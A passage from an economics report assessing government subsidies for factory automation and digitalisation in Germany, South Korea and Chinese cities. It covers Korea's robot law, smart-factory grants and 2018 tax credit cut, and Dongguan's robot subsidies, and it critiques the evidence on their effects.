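Germany's later programmes focused less on machinery. Industrie 4.0, the federal government's label since the early 2010s, refers to factories in which machines, parts and software exchange data. West German grants for computer-integrated manufacturing had roughly the same aim in 1988. The economics ministry funded advice centres and investment for the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized firms.

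The advice network, Mittelstand-Digital, has 29 centres. Their help is free and favours no particular supplier, according to the German science news service idw. But close support takes a lot of staff time. One centre worked with 36 firms over a longer period, and if all 29 did the same, they would reach only about 1,000 firms. That centre's clients included a restaurant in southern Hesse that began selling virtual whisky tastings, which has little to do with factory automation.

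Funding for the current centres ends in 2026. In December 2025 the ministry invited bids for a successor network, according to MyBusinessFuture's *SME Digital Hubs Overhaul by April 2026* (2026).

Digital Jetzt ("Digital Now") was a German federal grant for firms investing in digital technology. The ministry doubled the scheme's budget for one year, and Mittelstand in Bayern's *Digital-Förderung wird ausgeweitet* reported that €250 million was available. The scheme expired at the end of 2023, according to *Digitalization Funding for SMEs All Programs at a Glance*, a software vendor's guide.

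The Finnish results are a poor guide to what these programmes achieved, because Finnish firms spent the money on machinery. Hirvonen and colleagues found that between 1999 and 2018, Finnish industries that invested more in machinery did not increase their share of graduates any faster than others. An extra €1,000 of IT investment per worker per year, however, went with a rise of about one percentage point in the graduate share. This is only a correlation, and industries that were changing for other reasons may have bought more software. Still, it is a reason not to expect a software grant to create the same jobs for welders and machinists.

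Budgets and numbers of centres can't show how much of the investment would not have happened without the support. In Lerch, Schirrmeister and colleagues' *Zukunft Mittelstand-Digital* (2024), Fraunhofer ISI, which had evaluated the CIM grants, reviewed how digital technology had spread among small firms and what support was available to them. Estimates of what such support changed are unusual in Germany. The economic research institute ZEW reported that evaluators of German research and innovation support had only occasionally used difference-in-differences or similar methods, because they lacked data that followed the same firms over time.

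In *Studie zur Evaluation des KfW-Förderprogramms „ERP-Digitalisierungs- und Innovationskredit“* (2020), ZEW judged Germany's subsidised loans for digitalisation and innovation positively overall for 2017 to 2019. ZEW also estimated that each euro of aid from ZIM, a federal research grant programme, led firms to spend €1.90 on research, 90 cents of it their own money. Finnish firms added almost nothing of their own to each euro of machinery grant. But research is a different kind of spending, so the ZIM figure can't be used to estimate what Digital Jetzt achieved.

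National trends don't show the effect of Digital Jetzt either. The state development bank KfW (2025) reported that digitalisation activity among small and medium-sized firms had recently fallen, by 12 percentage points among research-intensive manufacturers. It attributed the fall mainly to the weak economy, especially poor exports, and to the end of a temporary boost from the pandemic. Someone comparing digitalisation before and after Digital Jetzt closed could easily mistake the effect of poor exports for the effect of losing the grant.

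## South Korea's robot law, smart factories and tax credit cut, 2008 to 2026

South Korea has the highest robot density in the world, and its government has had a law to promote robots since 2008. It also gives small manufacturers grants for smart factories, and since 2002 it has given firms a tax credit for buying automation equipment. In 2018 it cut the credit for medium and large firms but not for small ones. Researchers have mostly studied what happens when a government introduces a subsidy, so this was a rare chance to study a cut.

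### The robot law and its plans

The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) requires the government to write a plan for the robot industry every five years. It allows public institutions to give or lend money to people who develop or distribute robots, and it set up an agency to promote the industry and run pilot projects. The law also created things that have little to do with factories, including special investment companies that must put at least half their capital into the robot business, and "robotlands", areas with robot exhibition halls that can charge for entry.

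The law defines an "intelligent robot" as a machine that perceives its surroundings, discerns circumstances and moves voluntarily. A welding arm that repeats stored movements doesn't clearly qualify, although the IFR counts such machines. The law mainly helped robot makers and researchers, and it didn't set a grant for factories that buy robots.

The law was due to expire in June 2018, but the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) lists a version amended in October 2025. An earlier amendment, in force since November 2023, set operating conditions for outdoor delivery and patrol robots, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment bill for the Intelligent Robot Development and Distribution Promotion Act*.

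The third plan, for 2019 to 2023, did include help for buyers. Moon (2020), in *Government Supports Distribution of 1,500 Robots for Manufacturing and Service Industries*, reported that the government would support 1,500 robots that year, some of them in services such as caregiving. The following year's programme covered about 1,700 robots for work such as logistics and care, and 217 billion won of research, according to Joo (2021), in *217 Billion KRW Invested in Robot R&D This Year*. (A billion won was then worth about $850,000.)

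In December 2023 the government set much larger targets of a million robots by 2030 and more than 3 trillion won of public and private investment, according to Asia Economy's *Distribution of 1 Million Robots by 2030*. Korean factories install about 31,000 industrial robots a year, or some 220,000 in seven years, so most of the million would have to be service robots unless factory demand rose steeply. The fourth plan, which followed a month later, again set a goal for producers. It aims to raise the domestic share of advanced robot parts to 80% by 2030, according to Asia Economy's *Advanced Robot Parts Localization Rate Reaches 80%*.

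### Why Korea has so many robots

Korea had 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, according to the IFR. The latest figure is 1,066, but installations hardly fell, so the drop probably reflects revised data.

Korean manufacturers were installing many robots long before the 2008 law. They installed 5,462 in 1993, about half as many as the much larger United States (Braun 2026, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*). Installations then rose sharply around 2010 and caught up with Japan's. The timing is consistent with the law having an effect, but the law applied to the whole country, so there is no unaffected group of Korean factories to compare with.

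The industries that buy the robots are a better explanation. Jeong and Jo, in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*, found that robot and AI adoption is concentrated in large electronics and car firms. These firms make huge numbers of similar products, so automation pays off more easily for them than for Finland's small-batch manufacturers.

A country's mix of industries can greatly affect its robot density. Suppose that car and electronics plants everywhere have 3,000 robots per 10,000 workers and that other factories have 200. A country with 10% of its manufacturing workers in cars and electronics will have a density of 480, while a country with 30% will have 1,040, even though each type of factory has the same density in both countries.

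The plans also supported few robots. Even if all 1,500 robots in the 2020 programme had been industrial robots that nobody would have bought otherwise, they would have been under 5% of a year's installations. Installations have been flat since 2019, through the third plan and into the fourth, and IFR thinks they may grow in 2027 because of new investment by the car industry. Installations might have fallen without the plans, but there is no evidence in these figures that the plans caused Korea's lead.

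### Smart-factory grants

The Ministry of SMEs and Startups has subsidised smart factories since 2014. The central government pays up to half the cost, according to the OECD's *Korea's Smart Manufacturing Innovation Initiative*, and the firm normally chooses a supplier from an official online list of about 2,400. In a typical project, the industrial valve maker Daesung Tech bought software that tracks production in real time and traces defects, and the government paid half the cost.

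Under another version of the scheme, a large company shares the cost with a smaller one. LG Electronics and the government each paid 30% of the cost for LG's supplier Shinsung Delta Tech to develop automatic laser welding for washing machine drums, and the supplier paid the remaining 40%. Under a provincial scheme, food companies paid only 20% of the cost of an advanced system.

The government wanted 30,000 smart factories by 2022. It had supported 12,660 projects by the end of 2019 and 30,144 by the end of 2022. The pace then fell from about 5,800 projects a year in 2020–2022 to about 2,600 in 2023–2024 as the government cut the budget, and the total reached 35,282 in 2024. These totals count projects rather than separate factories or firms. According to the OECD, the first 32,662 projects involved 23,784 firms, about 15% of those eligible.

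Like East Germany's robot quota, this target counted a simple system the same as an advanced one, but Korean firms were free to refuse, and most had to pay a large part of the cost themselves. The first official survey, conducted between October 2024 and January 2025, found that 75.5% of companies with a smart factory were at the basic level, according to Venture Square's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups, Smart Manufacturing Innovation Survey*. The average company surveyed had fewer than 15 employees and may need only a basic system.

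### Most of the money bought software

Only 1.7% of the 2020 budget, 8.5 billion won out of 492.5 billion, was for manufacturing with robots, according to Kim in *Small and Medium Enterprises' 'Smart Manufacturing Innovation'*. If the robot grants covered half the price, and robots cost $22,000, Braun's average for Korean-made ones, 8.5 billion won would have supported about 650 robots, or around 2% of the country's installations in a year.

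Another 415 billion won went on building and upgrading smart factories. The budget doesn't divide this between software and machines, and some of it may have paid for robots. In the survey, about 76% of firms with smart factories had enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which handles things like orders, stock and accounts. Roughly 17% had controllers for machines, and 14% had a manufacturing execution system, which tracks work on the factory floor. These are shares of firms, not of spending, and they include firms that had no grant, but it seems safe to say that most of the money bought software.

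Only 0.1% of all the companies surveyed used AI in manufacturing. The government has since tried to raise that share with vouchers and factory AI programmes.

Firms in the survey most often paid for smart factories with their own money (56.9%). This suggests that many firms will buy such systems without a grant, so some of the subsidy may be deadweight. However, a firm that received a grant and paid half the cost itself might have given the same answer.

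### What the grants did for firms

According to the OECD, an internal evaluation of 7,052 participating firms found that productivity rose by 29% on average, quality improved by 42.1% and unit costs fell by 35.2%. In 2020 the ministry had given very similar figures for productivity and quality, but had put the fall in costs at only 15.9%. The firms reported much of this themselves, so the gains may be exaggerated.

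The Korea Federation of SMEs compared 824 participants in the scheme for large and small companies with 2,553 firms in the same industries and sales brackets that had no smart factory. Participants' operating profit rose by 26.1%, while the other firms' fell by 11.5%, according to Choi's *'Win-Win Smart Factory' SMEs Show 38%p Higher Operating Profit*. The two groups may have differed in many other ways. Samsung helped support these projects, and it may well have chosen to help suppliers that it was about to give more orders. The federation also helped run the scheme it was assessing.

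The Korea Development Institute, a government research institute, found more modest effects in surveys that followed firms from 2015 to 2017. Adopters produced more per day and had fewer defects, but the effect on their overall productivity or profit was limited over the two years. Similarly, firms that received machinery grants in Finland grew without any detectable gain in productivity.

*Evaluating the Economic Impact of Smart Factory Policies* (Park and Chang, *Systems*, October 2025) used propensity score matching to compare sales growth in subsidised and unsubsidised firms. Park and Chang estimated each firm's chance of getting a grant from its age, industry and sales in the year before. They then paired each recipient with an unsubsidised firm that had nearly the same estimated chance.

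| Extra sales growth of recipients, in percentage points | Supported in 2019 | Supported in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In 2019 | 4.3 | |
| In 2020 | 2.6 (not significant) | 4.8 |
| In 2021 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Yearly average over the whole period | 3.8 | 5.2 |

These differences are large enough to matter to a small firm. But only 73% of the 2019 recipients and 63% of the 2020 recipients had a close enough match, so the results do not cover the rest. The study also had no data on project costs.

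### What matching cannot rule out

Matching makes firms similar only in what researchers measure. For example, two parts makers might both be ten years old and each sell 5 billion won of parts a year. One has just won a big order and applies for a grant to help it cope. The other has no new orders and doesn't apply. They match perfectly on Park and Chang's three measures, but the first will grow faster with or without the grant.

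Park and Chang acknowledge that they couldn't account for things like the quality of managers. They argue that using sales growth instead of the level of sales gives their study some of the advantages of difference-in-differences. Using growth does account for lasting differences in firms' size, but not for any lasting differences in how fast they grow. They had only one year of sales data from before each grant, so they couldn't check whether the recipients were already growing faster than their matches. The Finnish study had five years of earlier data and the officials' own reports on each applicant.

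The timing of the gains makes this a serious problem. Firms supported in 2019 grew 4.3 points faster that same year, while they were still completing the project, so some of that growth must have come before the new system was running. The OECD notes that other Korean studies typically found gains in sales and employment only one or two years after adoption.

According to Park and Chang, Kim and Park (2022) also used matching but found no significant effect on adopters' sales. Adopters' assets grew most in the year of adoption, while the effect on employment became stronger over time. Park and Chang think the results differ because Kim and Park studied firms that adopted smart factories voluntarily, whereas the firms in their own study had government support. But it is not obvious why the same software would raise sales more when the government pays half the cost.

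The difference may instead come from the method. Park and Chang list the Kim and Park study as a 2025 paper on policy loans to smart-factory adopters, which combined matching with difference-in-differences. If that is the right paper, the study that found no effect on sales is the one that better accounted for differences between firms.

### The 2018 tax credit cut

Korea's tax credit for automation cuts a firm's tax bill by a percentage of the price of new equipment. Robots, computer-controlled machine tools, automated warehouses and equipment for processing semiconductors all qualify. Unlike accelerated depreciation, the credit comes on top of the normal deductions. A firm that owes too little tax to use the whole credit can use the rest in the following five years.

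A new government took office in May 2017 and wanted large companies to pay more tax. From 2018 it cut the credit by two percentage points for every firm that did not count as small:

| | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 | Credit on a $40,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 7% | 7% | $2,800, unchanged |
| Medium firms | 5% | 3% | $2,000, then $1,200 |
| Large firms | 3% | 1% | $1,200, then $400 |

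Newspapers called this a robot tax, although the government was still subsidising robots. ITIF (2026) also gets the rates wrong. It says the credit for large firms fell from 7% to 3%, but no group of firms had a cut that big. The mistake may come from the range of rates before the cut, which *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon) correctly gave as 3% to 7%.

*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) treats the cut as a natural experiment, meaning a change that affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to what the researchers are measuring. It compares robot installations in Korean industries with those in the same Japanese industries from 2014 to 2021, so that a worldwide slump in car sales, for example, would affect both countries. The full text is the first chapter of Braun's dissertation.

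Korean robot installations fell by 28% relative to Japanese ones, according to the chapter's introduction. The results section gives 30.2%, which matches the published coefficient. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 50%. A second version of the calculation, which uses the number of robots instead of proportional changes, gives a result that is not statistically significant.

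### Was it the tax credit?

The cut raised the after-credit price of a robot by about 2% for the firms it affected. That alone is unlikely to have reduced their robot purchases by 30%. Braun also cites tax records showing that only about a quarter of large firms used the credit, although firms that buy many robots were presumably more likely to use it.

Korean installations began to fall in 2017, when firms could still claim the old rate. Firms that know a subsidy is about to shrink should hurry to buy, which would have raised installations that year. The study's year-by-year comparison shows Korea and Japan moving in parallel before 2018, so the early fall doesn't disprove that the cut had an effect, but it suggests that something else also reduced installations.

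At the same time, the government also reduced tax credits for research at large firms and for safety equipment, and changed the corporate tax rate for companies with taxable profits above 300 billion won. Holtmann and colleagues excluded these companies from their analysis of company accounts, but could not exclude them from the robot statistics, which cover whole industries. These companies probably include some of the biggest robot buyers in Korea. Large firms may also have held back from buying robots because they expected the new government to raise their taxes further.

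The effect of the tax credit cut is also hard to isolate because a few firms buy most of the robots. A car maker that opens a new plant may install thousands of robots and then need hardly any for several years. If a few large Korean companies finished a round of investment around 2017, installations would have fallen even without the credit cut. Comparing Korean car makers with Japanese ones doesn't solve this, because they don't build their plants at the same time. Japanese installations also fluctuate a lot, and the pandemic may have affected the two countries differently.

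A second comparison, between Korean industries, avoids differences between countries. Industries in which more firms lost part of the credit had larger falls in installations. Those with the most affected firms installed about 76% fewer robots than those with the fewest, relative to what their earlier numbers would suggest. This supports the view that the credit mattered. But a 76% effect is even harder to explain by a 2% price rise, and industries with many large firms may have been cutting back for other reasons. The cut probably reduced robot purchases, but 28% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

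### Which firms invested less, and which hired more

Holtmann and colleagues also compared affected Korean firms with similar small firms that kept the full credit. Company accounts do not show robot purchases, so the researchers measured all investment in fixed assets, including buildings and software. Affected firms' yearly investment fell, relative to the other firms, by an amount equal to 2.8% of their total assets.

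The estimated effect is also remarkably large. The average firm in the sample had assets of about 70 billion won, and average investment was 6% of assets, or 4.2 billion won a year. Even if all of that investment had qualified for the credit, the cut would have cost the firm only about 84 million won, yet the estimate implies that it invested almost 2 billion won less.

The fall was concentrated in firms the study classed as financially constrained, whose investment fell by about 5% of assets. The other firms did not reduce their total investment. The study did not observe which firms had trouble borrowing. It used an index based on size and age, and classed the smaller and younger half of the sample as constrained. Splitting firms by how much cash they held gave similar results. If small, young firms do depend on the credit for cash, cutting it hurts the firms with the best case for a subsidy.

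The abstract of the study's 2025 version says that affected firms increased employment, while ITIF reports no significant effect on average. The full text supports ITIF. Employment at affected firms rose by about 2% relative to the others, well within the margin of error. Only the unconstrained firms had a significant increase, of about 4%. Their spending on staff didn't rise significantly, so they may have hired mostly lower-paid workers.

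Holtmann and colleagues conclude that unconstrained firms replaced robots with workers and constrained firms did not. But their estimate for constrained firms was an increase of about 2%, and the gap between the two groups is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. Better support comes from Kang and colleagues (2024), who studied the same reform and, according to Braun, found a 3.8% rise in employment and lower earnings per worker among firms with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won.

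Studies of Korean firms disagree on whether adopting robots reduces employment. A Bank of Korea paper found that employment growth was about 2% lower at firms with robots, according to Asia Economy's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, found that adopting robots increased employment but did not improve labour productivity.

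### Had firms bought too many robots?

After the cut, sales at unconstrained firms rose by about 6% relative to similar unaffected firms, and operating profit rose by about 19%. Holtmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the credit had led these firms to overinvest in automation, and that they did better once they invested the money elsewhere.

The idea makes sense in theory. The $40,000 robot in the earlier example had to bring in $6,000 a year to cover its full cost, including the taxpayer's share. For a medium firm to buy it, the robot needs to bring in only $5,700 a year with a 5% credit, or $5,820 with a 3% credit. The cut therefore stops medium firms from buying robots that would bring in between $5,700 and $5,820 a year, which is $180 to $300 less than their full cost.

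But a loss of $300 per robot is far too small to explain a 19% rise in profit. The larger, older firms in the affected group may simply have had a better few years than the independent small firms in the comparison group. The accounts also don't show whether the affected firms moved money from robots to better uses, because they record only total investment, which didn't change. The study also used the reform to estimate how the change in investment affected profits, but this can't work for firms whose investment the reform did not noticeably affect. The usual measure of how strongly the reform affected investment was 0.19 for these firms, and economists generally want at least 10.

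The tax credit may well have paid for some robots that were not worth their full cost, as any subsidy of this kind is likely to, but the study doesn't show that this was a large problem. Braun says the findings may not apply elsewhere, because Korea already had so many robots that an additional one was probably less useful there than it would be in other countries.

A 2025 opinion article in The Korea Times rejected robot taxes and called for raising the investment tax credit back to 10%. In the same example, a 10% credit would lower the hurdle to $5,400, so firms would buy robots that lose up to $600 a year. The credit could still be worthwhile if other firms learn from those robots, or if the buyers couldn't otherwise borrow enough. Large electronics and car companies, which buy most of Korea's robots, are unlikely to have trouble borrowing.

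## Chinese city subsidies for robot buyers, 2014 to 2017

China's central government set national targets for robots, but mostly left it to cities to subsidise firms that bought them. Two cities had such a subsidy in 2014, 23 had one by 2016, and 93, about a third of all Chinese municipalities, had one by 2023. Most of these subsidies favoured locally made robots. Meanwhile hundreds of small companies began making robots, largely from imported parts, and by the summer of 2016 officials in Beijing were warning of overinvestment.

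### From national targets to city payments

In 2013 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a guideline on developing the robot industry. Made in China 2025, the government's long-term plan for manufacturing, followed in May 2015 and put robots and advanced machine tools among ten priority industries. A five-year plan for robots, published in April 2016, set targets for Chinese brands to produce 100,000 robots a year by 2020 and for factories to have at least 150 robots per 10,000 workers, according to Belton, Graham and Xia in *‘Made in China 2025’ and the Limitations of US Trade Policy*.

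Provinces turned these goals into their own targets. Guangdong, the export province next to Hong Kong, published a robot action plan in December 2015, *广东省机器人产业发展专项行动计划（2015－2017年）*. It called for 50,000 new robots in three years, half of them Chinese, and for 1,950 manufacturers to start using robots. It listed the industries each city should automate, such as knives and scissors in Yangjiang, and encouraged cities to create whatever subsidies their budgets allowed.

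Local officials expected the subsidies to raise local GDP and make their record look better, according to an analysis in Worldcrunch. Dongguan, a factory city in Guangdong, gave its townships a similar incentive. They had to report their automation projects, and the city took the results into account when it assessed each township's industrial investment for the year. Machines that firms would have bought anyway presumably counted as much as any others.

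Dongguan's economy also fell short of its growth target in 2014, growing by about 7.6% instead of about 9%, according to China Daily (2015).

Cities that wanted a robot industry were competing for the same companies. Worldcrunch reported that 36 cities had made robotics a development focus by 2015, and that their combined targets were several times the national plan. Shenzhen alone aimed for 200 billion yuan of added value from robotics by 2020, while Guangdong, its province, aimed for a robot industry worth 60 billion yuan by the end of 2017. Shenzhen may have used a broader definition, but the gap is still very large.

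Belton and colleagues searched government websites in ten manufacturing provinces and ten cities and found 55 local policies to promote robots, all of which involved subsidies.

The sums that officials announced could be misleading. *US$154 billion rise of the robots planned for Pearl River Delta manufacturing*, by He, reports that Guangdong said it would spend 943 billion yuan within three years on replacing workers with robots. The provincial plan included 50,000 robots, which works out to almost 19 million yuan each, when a robot cost about 200,000 yuan (roughly $31,000). Most of the money must have been for other things, such as ordinary machinery, and much of it probably came from the firms.

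### What Dongguan offered

Dongguan began its "replace humans with machines" campaign in August 2014. The export province of Zhejiang used the same slogan. Dongguan's action plan, *东莞市推进企业“机器换人”行动计划（2014－2016年）* (2014), concentrated on industries with a lot of repetitive work, such as electronics, furniture and shoes. It set targets of 1,000 to 1,500 automation projects by 2016 and a rise in labour productivity at larger industrial firms from 80,000 yuan per worker in 2013 to at least 110,000.

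The city set detailed terms in 2015. In July 2017 it raised them for firms it had selected for a programme to double their size. The 2017 rules, *东莞市“倍增计划”试点企业产业政策倍增扶持实施细则*, give both sets:

| | Ordinary firms | Selected firms from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Any automation equipment | 10% of the cost, up to 2 million yuan | 20%, up to 4 million |
| Dongguan-made equipment | 15%, up to 3 million | 25%, up to 5 million |
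| Dongguan-made robots | 25%, up to 5 million | 30%, up to 6 million |
| Leased equipment | Interest for up to two years, at most 12% of the cost and 2.5 million | Interest for up to two years, at most 24% of the cost and 5 million |

Local equipment and robots qualified for the higher limits only if they made up more than half of a project's cost. Important demonstration projects also had higher limits.

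The action plan created a special fund for the campaign but did not give its size. If 1,500 projects had each received the usual maximum of 2 million yuan, the city would have spent 3 billion yuan. But a project had to cost at least 20 million yuan to receive the maximum, so the city probably spent far less.

Dongguan paid the 10% only after the firm had finished the project and officials had inspected it, so the lease subsidy was more useful to a firm that couldn't raise the full price. The lease subsidy could also be worth more. At 8% interest, the first two years of interest on a five-year lease exceed 12% of the price, so the firm would receive the full 12%.

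The subsidy strongly favoured Dongguan-made robots. An ordinary firm that bought a 200,000-yuan robot made elsewhere got 20,000 yuan back and so paid 180,000. A 240,000-yuan Dongguan robot would also have cost it 180,000, because the subsidy was 60,000. A local maker could therefore charge 20% more than an outside competitor at no extra cost to the customer.

The city had said openly that it wanted to help local makers. In *关于加快推动工业机器人智能装备产业发展的实施意见*, a policy document on robots and smart equipment from the same month as the action plan, it promised to use public money to steer buyers towards local machines. It said it was carrying out the ministry's 2013 guideline, and aimed for the local industry's output to reach 35 billion yuan by 2016. The city still wanted its factories to have access to foreign technology, and a separate fund paid 2% of the price of imported equipment, up to a million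 yuan per firm each year.

As well as money, Dongguan's action plan offered training courses, visits to automated factories and consultations with productivity advisers from Hong Kong and Taiwan.

### Who took the money

Belton and colleagues summarise a study in which Sharif and Huang visited nine Dongguan manufacturers in late 2015. Five had received the subsidy, and all nine felt they had to automate, mainly because the minimum wage was rising. Officials acknowledged that the subsidy would help firms that were planning to automate anyway, but they gave no estimate of this deadweight.

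In 2016, Cheng and colleagues conducted a larger survey of manufacturers in Guangdong and the inland province of Hubei. According to Belton and colleagues, only 15% of the firms that used robots had received a subsidy for them. The subsidised firms may have owned more robots than the others, so their share of the robots could be higher than 15%. But the subsidy cannot have been the main reason most of these firms began using robots, even in one of the most active provinces.

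The campaign's effect on jobs is less clear. Belton and colleagues report that two years of the Dongguan subsidy led to the loss of 190,000 jobs. According to China Daily (2016), the city's vice mayor, He Yu, said only about 20% of the manufacturers that had automated had laid anyone off. Both can be true, because factories can cut jobs by not replacing workers who leave. Neither figure shows how many of those jobs would have disappeared without the subsidy.

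### The terms in other cities

Dongguan was one of many Chinese cities that subsidised robots. Ma's catalogue of these subsidies lists 244 city policies from 2014 to 2023, an average of between two and three for each city that had any.

The subsidies usually covered 5 to 30% of a robot's cost, averaging about 17.5%. The average subsidy on a $40,000 robot would be $7,000, which Ma rounds up to $8,000. Korea's tax credit was worth at most $2,800 on the same robot. Dongguan's basic rate of 10% was below the Chinese average, but its 25% rate for local robots was well above it.

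About 85% of the policies set no condition on the buyer's size or qualifications. Another 7.5% required a minimum investment of more than $15 million, which only large firms could manage, 6.3% were for firms chosen by the local government, and 1.1% depended on the size of the firm. A subsidy open to all firms is simple to run and gives officials fewer chances to favour their friends, but it does not target financially constrained firms.

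Local preference was more common than any condition on the buyer:

| Robots that qualified | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Only locally made ones | 42.9% |
| All, with a higher rate for locally made ones | 28.1% |
| All, at the same rate | 29.0% |

At the average rate of 17.5%, a city that subsidised only local robots allowed a local maker to charge about 21% more than an outsider at the same cost to the buyer. Such rules also divide the national market. A company that wants its customers to get the subsidy in ten such cities may need a plant in each, even if one large plant would be cheaper to run.

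These percentages are shares of policies, not of money spent, so a small scheme in a minor city counts as much as a large one in Shenzhen. They also cover the whole decade, so the terms in the first few years may have differed somewhat.

Ma also examined which cities introduced a subsidy. Besides tax revenue and large manufacturers, the number of vocational schools and the amount of foreign investment helped to predict it, but the average wage did not. If cities had mainly been responding to expensive labour, those with higher wages should have been more likely to subsidise robots. The wage estimate is imprecise, but it better fits the idea that cities subsidised robots because they could afford to.

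### Eight hundred robot makers

Robot makers multiplied before most cities were paying buyers. In October 2014 The Star reported that industry insiders were warning that robot makers were "coming up like mushrooms". Only two cities had a buyer subsidy that year, so the increase must have started for other reasons, although Ma estimates that the subsidies later added to it.

One likely reason is that governments were paying robot makers directly. Futurism, summarising a Bloomberg column, reported that 77 local governments had policies to support robotics. Only 23 cities had a buyer subsidy by 2016, so many of the 77 were probably helping producers instead. Cities also built industrial parks for robot companies. According to Worldcrunch, some cities that had trouble filling their parks relaxed their conditions or offered large subsidies, but some parks still had too few firms to attract suppliers.

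The number of robotics companies depends on the definition. Belton and colleagues cite a rise from 221 in 2005 to 6,478 in 2015, which they attribute largely to subsidies. The business magazine Caixin counted about 800, leaving out very small firms and those that didn't make robots.

Even 800 companies was a lot for such a small market. Worldcrunch calculated from figures by Hu Yong, the head of a Chinese robotics website, that customers in China spent 14 billion yuan on robots in a year, buying about 70,000 at an average of 200,000 yuan each. Foreign makers took 85% of that, which left 2.1 billion yuan for Chinese ones. That averages about 2.6 million yuan for each of the 800 companies, the price of 13 robots.

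The true average was probably somewhat higher. Zhejiang Online (浙江在线, 2016) reported that Chinese brands sold 22,257 robots in 2015, more than twice as many as Hu's figures imply. At 200,000 yuan each, that would be about 5.6 million yuan per company. But Chinese robots tended to be cheaper than foreign ones, so the true average probably lies between this figure and the one based on Hu. In either case, the average company sold fewer than 30 robots a year, which would bring in very little money to pay for a factory and a research department. A few larger makers must have sold far more, so many of the others must have sold hardly any.

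Most of the companies also depended on other firms' technology. A robot arm needs precise gears, called reducers, and servomotors that control its position. Together these account for about 60% of the cost of making a robot, according to Belton and colleagues, and the reducers came mainly from Japan. At a Shenzhen Stock Exchange forum in 2015, *创业家思享汇第十一期*, the host put the Chinese share of the market at only 30% and said that even those robots relied mostly on imported core parts. A company that buys its reducers and motors does only the simpler remaining work, which competitors can easily copy.

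The subsidies did little to change this. If a city pays 25% of the price of any locally made robot, a maker gains as much from a robot with Japanese gears as from one with its own gears, unless the rules require local parts. Guangdong planned research projects on reducers, motors and controllers, so officials knew about the problem, but assembling arms brought in money much sooner than developing parts. Stieler (2022) argues in *How realistic is China’s five-year plan for robotics?* that the subsidies created huge overcapacity in assembling arms while makers neglected the key parts, and that their margins were then too thin to pay for research. Stieler is a consultant to the industry and gives no figures for this overcapacity, but the account fits the numbers from the time. Chinese makers improved later.

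### How much of it was fraud?

Chinese robot makers relied heavily on subsidies. Belton and colleagues report that subsidies provided 40% of the profits of four listed Chinese robot makers, and that one of them, Estun, would have lost money in 2015 without government support. A Nanjing company said that robot subsidies made up 65% of its 2015 net profit, according to IndustryWeek. *Chinese robotics makers feast on government subsidies* (Li and Chen, 2016) reported that local governments had put hundreds of millions of yuan into the industry in the first half of 2016.

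None of this is fraud, because a company does nothing wrong by taking a grant it qualifies for, even if the grant wastes public money.

The evidence of cheating is much weaker. Worldcrunch said subsidies "may have" encouraged fraudulent claims and faked production capacity, among other things. Asian Robotics Review quoted a more specific allegation, that some firms opened, collected a grant, closed and did the same in the next city, but the quotation is unsourced and doesn't identify any firm or city. Stieler says that political connections often mattered more than technical ability in who got subsidies. That would be favouritism, which doesn't require a false claim.

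Some fraud is likely, given how much money was available and how many new companies applied for it. But there is no reliable figure for how many firms cheated or how much they took. The claim that fraud was widespread rests on general statements in the press.

The more specific allegations are also about robot makers, not the factories that bought robots. Dongguan's buyer subsidy would have been harder to abuse, because the buyer had to spend the money first and pass an inspection. But a buyer and a local maker could still have agreed to invoice a 200,000-yuan robot at 300,000 yuan, which would have raised the subsidy from 50,000 yuan to 75,000, and shared the extra 25,000.

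### The warnings from Beijing

Within months of publishing its five-year plan, the ministry that had promoted robots was warning of a trend towards overinvestment in robotics. Wang Weiming, a deputy director of the ministry's equipment department, gave the warning at an industry conference in July 2016 (Liu, 2016, *Industry regulator wants moderate development in robotics*).

In November 2016 a different Wang, at the State Council's research centre, wrote that China had a big demand for robots but was not a major maker of them, mainly because it lacked the core technology (Wang, 2016). Wang also thought that only certain parts of manufacturing were short of workers. If so, dozens of cities had little reason to run the same campaign.

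In early 2016 Xin Guobin, a vice minister, had stressed in *中国机器人产业的发展* how important it was to build up a robot industry. But in March 2017 he gave the clearest warning, telling reporters that there was a risk of "overcapacity of low-end products" (Xinhua, 2017). He said that China had more than 800 robotics companies, and that production had risen by 34.3% in 2016 to 72,400 robots. *Govt mulls new steps in robotics industry* (Fan, 2017) reported that more than 20 provinces and cities were treating robotics as a key industry, and that over 40 robot parks were open or under construction. Worldcrunch's earlier figure of hundreds of parks was probably an exaggeration. Xin promised guidelines and stricter requirements for new companies.

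Neither official gave a utilisation rate, so their warnings don't show how much capacity was idle. There could have been overcapacity even though production was rising, since capacity may have been growing faster.

The warnings were mainly about companies that made robots, and cities kept paying the firms that bought them. In Ma's data, 40 more cities introduced a buyer subsidy in the few years after 2016. Dongguan doubled its basic rate for selected firms four months after Xin spoke. The city expected these firms to grow quickly, so many would probably have bought new machines anyway. The new rates cut the premium that local robot makers could charge these customers over outsiders from 20% to about 14%, but only because the city was paying more for everyone's machines.

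## How the Chinese subsidies affected productivity and firms of different size

Most of the robot subsidies that Chinese cities introduced from 2014 were open to firms of any size, but larger firms seem to have gained the most. In Ma's October 2024 study, larger industrial firms grew faster in cities that paid a subsidy, while fewer new manufacturers opened there. In the study's model of Chinese industry, a 20% subsidy raises output but lowers total factor productivity, because too many of the extra robots go to firms that already have plenty.

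### How the study compared cities

Ma's data cover 282 cities, home to about 92% of China's population. The study uses synthetic difference-in-differences to compare the 63 cities that had subsidised robot buyers by 2020 with a weighted average of the 219 that had not.

The method sorts the 63 cities into groups by the year their subsidy began. For each group, it gives every unsubsidised city a weight, so that the weighted average of those cities followed the same trend as the group before the subsidy. Suppose robot patents had been growing by 20% a year in the cities whose subsidies started in 2016. Two unsubsidised cities with growth of 10% and 30% could match this if they had equal weight. Any later difference between the group and the weighted average is the estimated effect, which the method then averages over all the groups.

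| | Estimated effect of the subsidy |
|---|---|
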